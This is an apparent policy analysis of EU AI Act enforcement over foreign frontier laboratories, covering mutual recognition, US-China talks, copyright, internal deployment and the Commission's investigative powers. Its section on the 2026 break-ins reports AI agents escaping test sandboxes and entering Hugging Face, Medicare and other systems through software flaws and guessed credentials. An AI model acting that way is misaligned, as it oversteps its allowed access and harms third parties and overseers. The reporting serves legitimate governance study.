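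### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition is a smaller step, in which two regulators agree to accept each other's evaluations. The EU and the United States have done this for medicines since 2019. European authorities normally rely on American inspections of drug factories in the United States, and vice versa. For AI, an American agency would test a Californian model and send its report to the AI Office, which would not demand its own access to the model. This could have worked even under the export order of June 2026, which did not bar American testers. Washington would still have had to decide how much of the report Europeans could read.

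Under certification, a home state has to regulate its laboratories and let outsiders judge its regulator. Every member also gives up some trade with uncertified states, including allies. Mutual recognition requires less of the home state, which only has to run serious tests and share the results. The regulating state gives up more, because it has to trust foreign officials whose government may regard the laboratory as a strategic asset. It may also have to accept gaps in the testing. For example, American testers might closely examine the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons but not test at all for the manipulation that worries the Commission.

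The EU could not simply copy the medicines agreement today, because American law does not require frontier models to pass a safety test. The AI Office could use an American report as evidence, but only if the laboratory had agreed to the test.

### Networks, institutes and embedded evaluators

The closest thing to a joint testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes with ten members, not including China. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and they are developing shared methods for evaluating models and documenting the results. The network cannot inspect laboratories, but its technical work matters for mutual recognition, since the AI Office could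 hardly accept American test results if the two sides measured the same danger differently. Christoph adds that regulators elsewhere could build on what the EU learns through its new powers, if the information is useful and portable.

National institutes do the actual testing, mostly by agreement with companies that can withhold their next model, as Britain's institute found with Mythos 5.1.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could study a model well before its release, which no European agency managed to do with Mythos. But these pledges are voluntary, and the companies can withdraw them. A European regulator would learn the results only if the evaluator's contract allowed it, and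 another order like that of 12 June would shut out any evaluator who was a foreign national.

Treaties have contributed little so far. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the AI recommendations of the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO are not binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but by March 2026 no signatory had ratified it.

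### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two main home states, have started to talk about AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to add a separate channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

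The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. It gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), an article from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents have already gained such access to the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, and to an Australian government health portal. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost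 Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that companies report incidents within about 72 hours.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. At the summit on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

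Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' account of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no formal session of the dialogue and no progress on the incident channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, had suggested that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

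These arrangements include only the United States and China. If a Chinese model shut down a hospital in Lyon, the channel would not oblige China to tell France. Europeans could still benefit indirectly. The US government cannot report incidents to China unless American companies report them to it first, and no general federal law requires them to. Once it had those reports, it could share them with allies without a new system, though this would take a political decision.

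### What smaller states would gain

A laboratory that ignores a request from Kenya risks losing only a few customers, and Kenya would find it hard to staff an institute that could check the laboratory's claims. To solve both problems, Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that could monitor firms for any state that asked, while that state kept the power to punish them. A state with a small market would also gain leverage from the other members' markets, because a laboratory could sell to any member only if its home state had a certificate.

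The scheme could start without the United States or China. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the longer report, suggests that just a few major players might begin and draw in others through trade. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made a broader case for coalitions when he urged middle powers (countries with some influence in world affairs but less than the United States or China) to act together on AI and other issues. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than 750 million people and an economy somewhat larger than the American one, so a laboratory could not abandon their markets as it could Kenya's.

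Membership also has drawbacks. Poorer states might have little say over the standards, particularly if the organisation reserved board seats for the most advanced countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A Kenyan company that relied on a cheap Chinese model might also lose access to it because China had not passed an audit. The same complaint is made about European rules, although Kenya would have had a vote in this organisation.

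### Consent from the two states that matter most

The main objection is that the United States and China have to agree, and they have the most reason to refuse. Each fears that inspections would slow its laboratories or reveal their secrets to the other. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear energy, where the states that had weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

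ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, proposes a narrow agreement, with binding rules only for extreme dangers, such as loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and only for the most powerful systems. Everything else would remain a national matter. The proposal is modeled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. The US government also has its own reason to consider certification, because it would give American companies the single safety inspector that the government says they need.

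Trade conditions have also brought reluctant states into treaties before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to ban imports of those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to them. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. China and India had also held out, and joined after the members set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

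The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would be harder to repeat for AI. The United States had pushed for the protocol, and DuPont, its largest producer of the chemicals, was developing substitutes. The ban therefore worked on countries with much less economic weight than the coalition behind it, while an AI coalition of middle powers would have to influence the largest AI-producing country. In 1993 the parties also gave up on banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because they did not consider it feasible. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

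The United States and China have both resisted a trade condition of this kind in aviation. In 2012 the EU began to charge foreign airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary bar American airlines from doing so. The EU suspended the charge for flights between Europe and other continents, and in 2016 the UN's aviation body adopted a weaker scheme for international flights. European pressure had helped persuade both governments to negotiate, but the result was much closer to what they wanted than to what the EU wanted.

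## Does EU law reach what happens inside a laboratory abroad?

While the laboratories' home states hold back from an agreement, the EU has to rely on its own AI Act, which binds a foreign provider once it places a model on the European market. Much of the risk arises earlier. Before a model is available in the EU, a laboratory copies millions of works to train it, lets its own staff use it for months and may lose control of it in a test. The Act has rules that bear on each of these stages, but lawyers disagree about how far they apply to conduct outside the EU.

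### Training on protected works

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or data, on any work the miner can lawfully access. Rights holders can opt out, but for online works they must do so in a form software can read. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. The article does not mention where the training takes place, but Recital 106 in the Act's preamble adds that the duty applies wherever the provider does the copying.

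*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a policy brief from a project that Meta and Google supported, explains that the recital is meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. But copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying on its own soil, so a French novelist relies on French copyright in France and on American copyright in Texas. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim in a London court over the training of Stability AI's image model because it had no evidence that the company had trained the model in Britain.

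Suppose a laboratory copies the novelist's website to servers in Texas although she has opted out. American law has no such opt-out. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, though one of them did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. If a Texas court agreed, the laboratory would have infringed neither American copyright nor French copyright, which does not apply in Texas. It would still have fallen short of recital 106. Quintais therefore asks whether a company may release in Europe a model that it trained lawfully at home under different rules.

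The EU can answer that the AI Act regulates the sale and leaves the lawfulness of the copying to American courts. Quintais describes the Act as public law built on product safety, whereas copyright gives private owners rights to enforce themselves. A provider that breaches Article 53(1)(c) does not automatically infringe copyright. The novelist could complain to the AI Office but could not sue under the Act. The EU's 2023 deforestation law, which it has postponed more than once, similarly bars the sale of cocoa grown on land cleared after 2020, even where local law allowed the clearing.

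A critic would reply that countries balance the interests of authors and developers differently. In *Google v CNIL*, the Court of Justice did not require worldwide removal of links, partly because countries also differ in how they balance privacy and access to information. And because the laboratory trains one model for everyone, European opt-outs would also determine what the model used in Ohio has learned.

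A recital also has less legal force than an article. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice said that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot be one. The court has since refused to let recitals override the articles they introduce.

The Commission can argue that recital 106 only explains how far Article 53(1)(c) extends, since the article does not mention location and the recital does not contradict it. A provider can reply that the article refers to EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Texas, so any duty there would come from the recital alone. The Commission has the slightly better argument, because the judges in *Google v CNIL* looked for a sign that the legislature meant to cover conduct abroad, and recital 106 is an unusually plain one.

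A fine for training done abroad would still be risky. According to Quintais, it is unclear whether the duty to have a "policy" means full compliance, reasonable efforts or just a formal document, and rights holders have not settled on a single technical standard for opting out. A laboratory that honoured the most common opt-out signals but missed others could argue that it had done what the article requires.

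### Use by the laboratory's own staff

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo calls this internal deployment, which means making a model or system available only within the developer's own organisation. Internal models are often the most capable. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that they were about two months ahead of public models on average. Laboratories also use them to design and train their successors, and some researchers fear that this could make AI development too fast for people to understand or control.

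California's SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use. The AI Act does not mention internal use, so whether the Act covers it depends on how one reads Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope. That article distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the interface, tools and permissions it needs to carry out tasks. Pistillo examines four ways internal use might fall within that scope.

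| Part of Article 2(1) | Applies to | How it might cover internal use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Putting into service | Systems | The provider supplies a system for its own use in the EU | Does not cover use that stays abroad |
| (a) Placing on the market | Systems and models | The provider makes it available on the EU market for its own business | Stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
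| (b) Deployers in the EU | Systems | Staff in a European office use a system | Does not cover staff elsewhere |
| (c) Output used in the EU | Systems | Staff in the EU use what a system abroad has produced | Does not mention models |

The output rule in Article 2(1)(c) could extend furthest into a foreign laboratory. In Pistillo's example, a company outside the EU builds a highly capable system and uses it only there, to speed up its AI research. It then shares the research results with staff in the EU, who use them in their work. The rule might apply because the system's output is used in the EU, even though the system itself is not.

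Even then, the EU would gain little, because the Act's heavy duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. A research assistant for engineers is not normally one of them. The duties to evaluate a frontier model and reduce its risks fall on model providers, so the Commission needs a way to bring the model itself within the Act.

Recital 97 of the AI Act may extend the law to models used only inside a company. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than a broad reading of "market", because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, so most internal models would be part of some system.

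The Act defines "putting into service" as supply for use in the EU. If engineers in a Dublin office work with the unreleased model, the company has arguably put a system into service there, and under recital 97 the Act would then cover the model too. If only engineers in San Francisco work with the model and send their results to Dublin, the output rule may cover the system, but recital 97 does not extend the Act to the model. A laboratory could therefore weaken the EU's claim considerably by denying its European staff access to unreleased models.

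Recital 97 also has an exception for a provider's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception would cover a model that summarises staff meetings, but probably not one that writes the training code for the next commercial model, since customers will buy that model.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that leaving out internal general-purpose models could produce a law that covers weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. This is a fair argument about what would be sensible, but legislators who wrote a product safety law may have accepted the gap. Pistillo regards the question as open.

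### The research exemptions and the duty in Article 55

Two exemptions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity that takes place before a provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service.

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation for the difference. That regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include pilot plants and full-scale production. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study whether safety training corrects it, but not a model that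 a laboratory uses to improve its next product.

The chemicals analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. It also isn't always possible to tell in advance whether an experiment will end up in a product. But the word "sole" makes the exemption narrow on any reading, and a laboratory can't claim it just by calling something a research model.

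Article 2(8) is broader, but its last sentence excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 55 suggests that development before release is not wholly exempt, because part of the article would otherwise have little to apply to. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and to report serious incidents.

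The Commission resolves the conflict by treating the duties as continuous. It told Soares, who reported it in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the provider retires the model. All development and use after that run starts belongs to the same lifecycle, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a note on the Commission's position by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

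Other parts of the Act support applying it to a laboratory's work before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before the first release. It would make little sense to require safety work before the release of a model intended for sale in Europe and then ignore how the laboratory did that work.

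The weakness of the Commission's view is that it leaves Article 2(8) with little effect for frontier models, although the article expressly mentions models. Both provisions keep some effect if the duties apply only to models that reach the EU market, but also cover how those models were developed. On that reading, abandoned experiments and models never offered to anyone in Europe stay exempt.

### The break-ins of 2026

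The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a cybersecurity test. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, OpenAI's models bypassed the protections of an isolated test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in internal software, and reached the internet. They then compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. Several hundred agents were involved.

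Anthropic's three incidents had a simpler cause. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Claude entered the systems of three organisations, mostly by exploiting weak passwords and poorly protected services. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test after guessing credentials.

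Whether the AI Act applied depends on which model was involved. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face. Anthropic named two models with commercial users, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and one internal model. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the provider places a model on the market, so it cannot cover a test of Opus 4.7 run after the model's release in Europe, and Article 55 applies in full to such a test.

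The unreleased models are a harder case. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that lawyers have not agreed on whether the AI Office can use its powers over a model before its release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. OpenAI can argue that it is not the research model's provider under EU law, and owes no duties for it, because it never supplied the model to anyone in Europe.

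The EU might reply that a model that escapes into other companies' computers is no longer in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents whether it is still in testing as the question the incidents raise. The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives the EU's argument some support, especially against Anthropic, whose model operated outside a simulation. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate test, and neither company meant to run one.

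A more basic problem with the argument is that losing an exemption does not bring a model within the Act. Article 2(1)(a) requires that a provider place the model on the market, and breaking into a European company is not a way of supplying it. Under the *Intel* judgment, a foreseeable effect on Europe is enough for EU competition law to apply to conduct abroad. International law might well allow the EU to adopt the same rule for AI models, but the legislature did not do so.

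The Commission has better arguments that do not depend on the escape. If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the Commission can treat the two as one model already on the market. If staff in a European office used the research model as part of an internal system, recital 97 may apply. The break-in may also be evidence about the models OpenAI sells in Europe, because a company that tests its commercial models in the same environments should have assessed the risk that those models would escape.

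This last argument seems close to the Commission's own. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. Article 55 refers to "possible" risks at EU level, so the Commission would not have to show that a European company had suffered harm. OpenAI could answer that a fault in testing one experimental model is weak evidence about its safeguards for others, but it would need to show the AI Office how the two cases differ.

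The companies' promises under the Code of Practice may also help the Commission. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. He also thinks regulators could require limits on internet access until a provider has fixed a safety problem. Restricting the model involved might achieve less, because the provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another.

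In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required. If so, the Commission already believes that an incident in testing can trigger a duty to report under the Act. OpenAI might dispute that this was a "serious incident", which the Act defines by harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

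Timing is a further obstacle, because the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins happened before the article on fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties already existed, but a company could object to being fined for conduct that was not subject to fines at the time. If a company's failure to assess risks continued after that date, it would be easier to punish.

EU law outside the AI Act may fill some gaps. If an agent entered a server in France, French prosecutors could rely on the ordinary offence of unauthorised access to a computer, which does not depend on any sale, but they would have to prove intent. Gori points to the EU's new rules on liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He considers it an open question whether that claim is enough or whether what the company did to prevent the loss of control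 also matters. The rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so they do not apply to these cases.

### Requests in October, answers in November

In October 2026, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described the Office's requests to providers in two speeches that month, but did not name the companies in the second. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

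According to Bloomberg, the Commission also asked for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how each company had changed its risk assessments since. According to KultureGeek, each company received two requests, which may include the general ones sent in August, and the companies answered on 24 November.

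On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not opened either case by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Headlines that call the requests an investigation are therefore premature.

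A formal case would probably be the first test of the Act's scope, and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling. The Commission can reduce the risk of losing by concentrating on models that were on sale in Europe at the time. But such a narrow case would not cover the internal research model, which had the largest role at Hugging Face.

### Files on an Australian health portal

Australia faced a similar problem but had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), from the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, mentions access to a Medicare portal among the cases involving OpenAI's agents. An agent had opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

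Australia's national AI plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws. The most relevant here is the federal Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data. It applies if the result occurs in Australia, even if the person acted abroad. The offence does not depend on whether OpenAI had released the model, so on this point Australian law covers more of what happens inside a foreign laboratory than the AI Act does.

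Proving the offence is much harder. Prosecutors have to show that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, but the agent may have chosen the target without instruction from staff. Australian law can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a failed safeguard in a test is weak evidence of such a culture. Even a successful prosecution would punish the intrusion without letting a regulator examine how OpenAI contains its models.

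The government also had no firm right to prompt notice from OpenAI. Australia's rules on data breaches and on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure put the duty to report on whoever holds the data or runs the system, which for a Medicare portal is the government itself. Unless its own staff noticed the intrusion, the government depended on OpenAI to say when it had happened and what the agent had seen. Article 55 at least puts the reporting duty on the developer, if the incident is serious and the model falls under the Act.

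A parliamentary inquiry can ask about any of this without settling which law applies. Committees of the Australian parliament can summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can punish a refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of 25,000 Australian dollars for a company. These powers work against an OpenAI employee in Sydney, but an engineer in San Francisco can ignore the summons, and a committee can't obtain test records held on American servers unless the company agrees to send them. The fine would give OpenAI no reason to cooperate, though the company might still do so because it wants Australian customers and a public refusal would look bad.

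## The EU's formal powers over a foreign provider, step by step

The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses to answer its questions, and it can demand access to the provider's model. An Australian committee, by contrast, can do little if OpenAI declines to explain how it contains its models. The Commission's powers come from Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act, which apply equally to a laboratory in San Francisco and to Mistral in France. However, the Commission cannot search the San Francisco laboratory, so it relies on the company's staff in California to supply the information and access.

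The EU published an amendment to the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, and it was due to take effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment gave the AI Office new powers over finished AI systems but did not change Articles 90 to 94, which cover investigations of models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure.

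Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco sells a frontier model in the EU. It has a representative in Dublin and a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros. Researchers at a Dutch university find that the model, despite its safeguards, will write working attacks on software that hospitals use.

### How a case starts

The finding could reach the AI Office through its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons. A simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert needs 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

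Alerts about the category are useful when a provider fails to notify the Commission. A developer in Shenzhen might not disclose that it had used more than 10^25 operations in training, but experts can often estimate the figure from the model's size and the amount of training data.

The laboratory does not have to do anything when the panel sends an alert, and the Commission may decide not to act. If the Commission does act, it must first inform the European AI Board, where the member states' governments are represented. The panel can work without cooperation from anyone outside the EU, using published research and tests that any paying customer could run. If it needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider.

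*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two other routes to the AI Office. A company that builds a product on the model can file a signed complaint under Article 89(2), with reasons and evidence. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to send test results that no European official could seize. She would be taking a risk, because California's SB 53 protects some laboratory employees who report dangers to American authorities but not those who report to foreign ones.

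The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, so a novelist would have to write to the Office informally if a laboratory ignored their opt-out.

### The request for information

The Commission would probably talk to the laboratory before demanding anything. Its online FAQ entry, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls technical compliance dialogues the Commission's "first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these talks since 2025 and plans to use its formal powers when the talks are not enough. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before each formal step, but the Office may skip it.

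The Commission can make a formal request without an alert or even a suspicion. According to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, it may request the documentation that a provider must already keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum period for a reply, but under the procedural rules the Commission must take the provider's interests into account when it sets the deadline, and it can grant an extension if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

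In the hospital case, the Commission might ask for the full results of the cyber tests that the laboratory ran before release, which the laboratory or its representative must supply. A lawyer may answer on the laboratory's behalf, but the laboratory remains responsible for any errors. As in the Shenzhen case, the Commission can get the technical documentation from the representative in Dublin, but someone in California has to find and send the raw test results.

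The AI Office can also make a "simple request" for information about an AI system. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore this request but can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 has no equivalent voluntary request for models.

The Commission's main difficulty is checking whether an answer is complete. If the laboratory left out its worst result, the Commission would probably learn this only from a whistleblower or by testing the model itself.

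### Access for an evaluation

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model on either of two grounds after consulting the Board. It may assess compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or investigate dangers at EU level from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert. On the second ground, it doesn't have to request documents first, which could save weeks if attacks on hospital software are already circulating.

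The Commission can request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions and receive answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code shows how engineers trained a model and how they run it, but little about what it can do. The model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

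The procedural rules are more specific and allow the Commission to request the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and may set a minimum speed so that the provider cannot offer a connection too slow to be useful. The provider may also have to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

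Evaluators learn something different about the hospital attacks from each level of access. Through the ordinary API, they learn what a customer can get past the filters. With the filters off, they learn what a criminal could do after finding a new way around them. If they can also retrain the model slightly, they can check for abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Without logging, the laboratory cannot learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

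A laboratory would probably object most to handing over its weights, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model. The rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the laboratory could argue that testing on its own servers is enough. It would be right for most purposes, and the Commission would also avoid responsibility for guarding a very valuable file.

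The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must first consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but testing firms often depend on such contracts for income. Irregular, the company that misconfigured Anthropic's cyber tests, knows how to test frontier models because laboratories pay it to do so. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess these models. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, without a call for applications.

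Evaluation is the step that depends most on cooperation from outside the EU. If a foreign laboratory doesn't grant special access, European evaluators can test only what it sells to everyone. Its home government can also forbid that access, as the US order of June 2026 would have done. Open-weight models are an exception, because the Commission can download and test them without asking the developer or its government.

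### Inspections, but not of models

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the AI Office much stronger powers over finished AI systems. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example. National authorities supervise the exceptions, which include systems for critical infrastructure, courts and many regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

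For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. But the legislators limited these inspections to premises "located in the Union", in keeping with the old rule against exercising power in another state's territory.

Articles 91 to 93 contain no power of inspection for models, even inside the EU. In a case about a model, the Commission can only put its questions to the company or its representative. The Financial Express reports that regulators can interview employees during investigations, which is true of inspections of AI systems but not of cases about models.

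An inspection of a system might still help with a case about the model inside it. If the laboratory has an office in Dublin, officials investigating its chatbot could examine data there "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". That might include files on American servers that Dublin staff can open. The Commission similarly sought emails held in China through Nuctech's Dutch and Polish offices. The Omnibus limits the use of the material to the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules for models. The laboratory would object if officials came to check whether the chatbot told users that it was a machine and left with its cyber test results. A judge might well agree, because the Office must state the subject of an inspection in advance.

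### Measures and commitments

Suppose the laboratory gives access and the evaluators confirm that the model can help attack hospitals. The Commission can now request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
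- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for frontier models. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can require a better filter against hospital attacks, and it needs access to carry out that evaluation. A laboratory could delay the requirement by refusing access, though it could be fined for refusing.

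A restriction or withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate" and doesn't depend on an evaluation. On the wording alone, the Commission could more easily take an uncooperative laboratory's model off the market than make the laboratory add a filter. EU judges would probably ask whether a milder measure could have worked, but a laboratory that had blocked the milder measure would have a weak objection.

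The measures in the article are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The laboratory's own staff would have to carry out most measures, such as blocking European accounts or limiting the model to vetted customers. A recall could work for copies on a few customers' machines, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission may also order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that would show an infringement unless the provider rebutted it.

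A provider could argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. Under the Act, the Commission was to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal and that the interim order only brings the withdrawal forward. The EU's courts have not yet had to decide this.

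Most laboratories would rather negotiate. The provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk at EU level. The laboratory in San Francisco might promise to check the identity of users who ask for attack code and to have an outside firm test its filters quarterly. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and close the matter.

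Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies settle cases in the same way. The Commission would get changes inside an American laboratory without having to prove an infringement, and the laboratory would avoid a public finding against it.

If the laboratory breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the laboratory for the breach alone. The Omnibus expressly allows this for AI systems, but Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, does not list broken commitments as grounds for a fine. The Commission might have to show that the laboratory had also infringed the Act or ignored a measure.

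### The right to a hearing

Providers have procedural rights when the Commission takes measures against them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reprints the recital that extends the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance to these providers. Article 18 requires an authority to hear the company before acting, give its reasons, and explain how to appeal. The company gets at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent.

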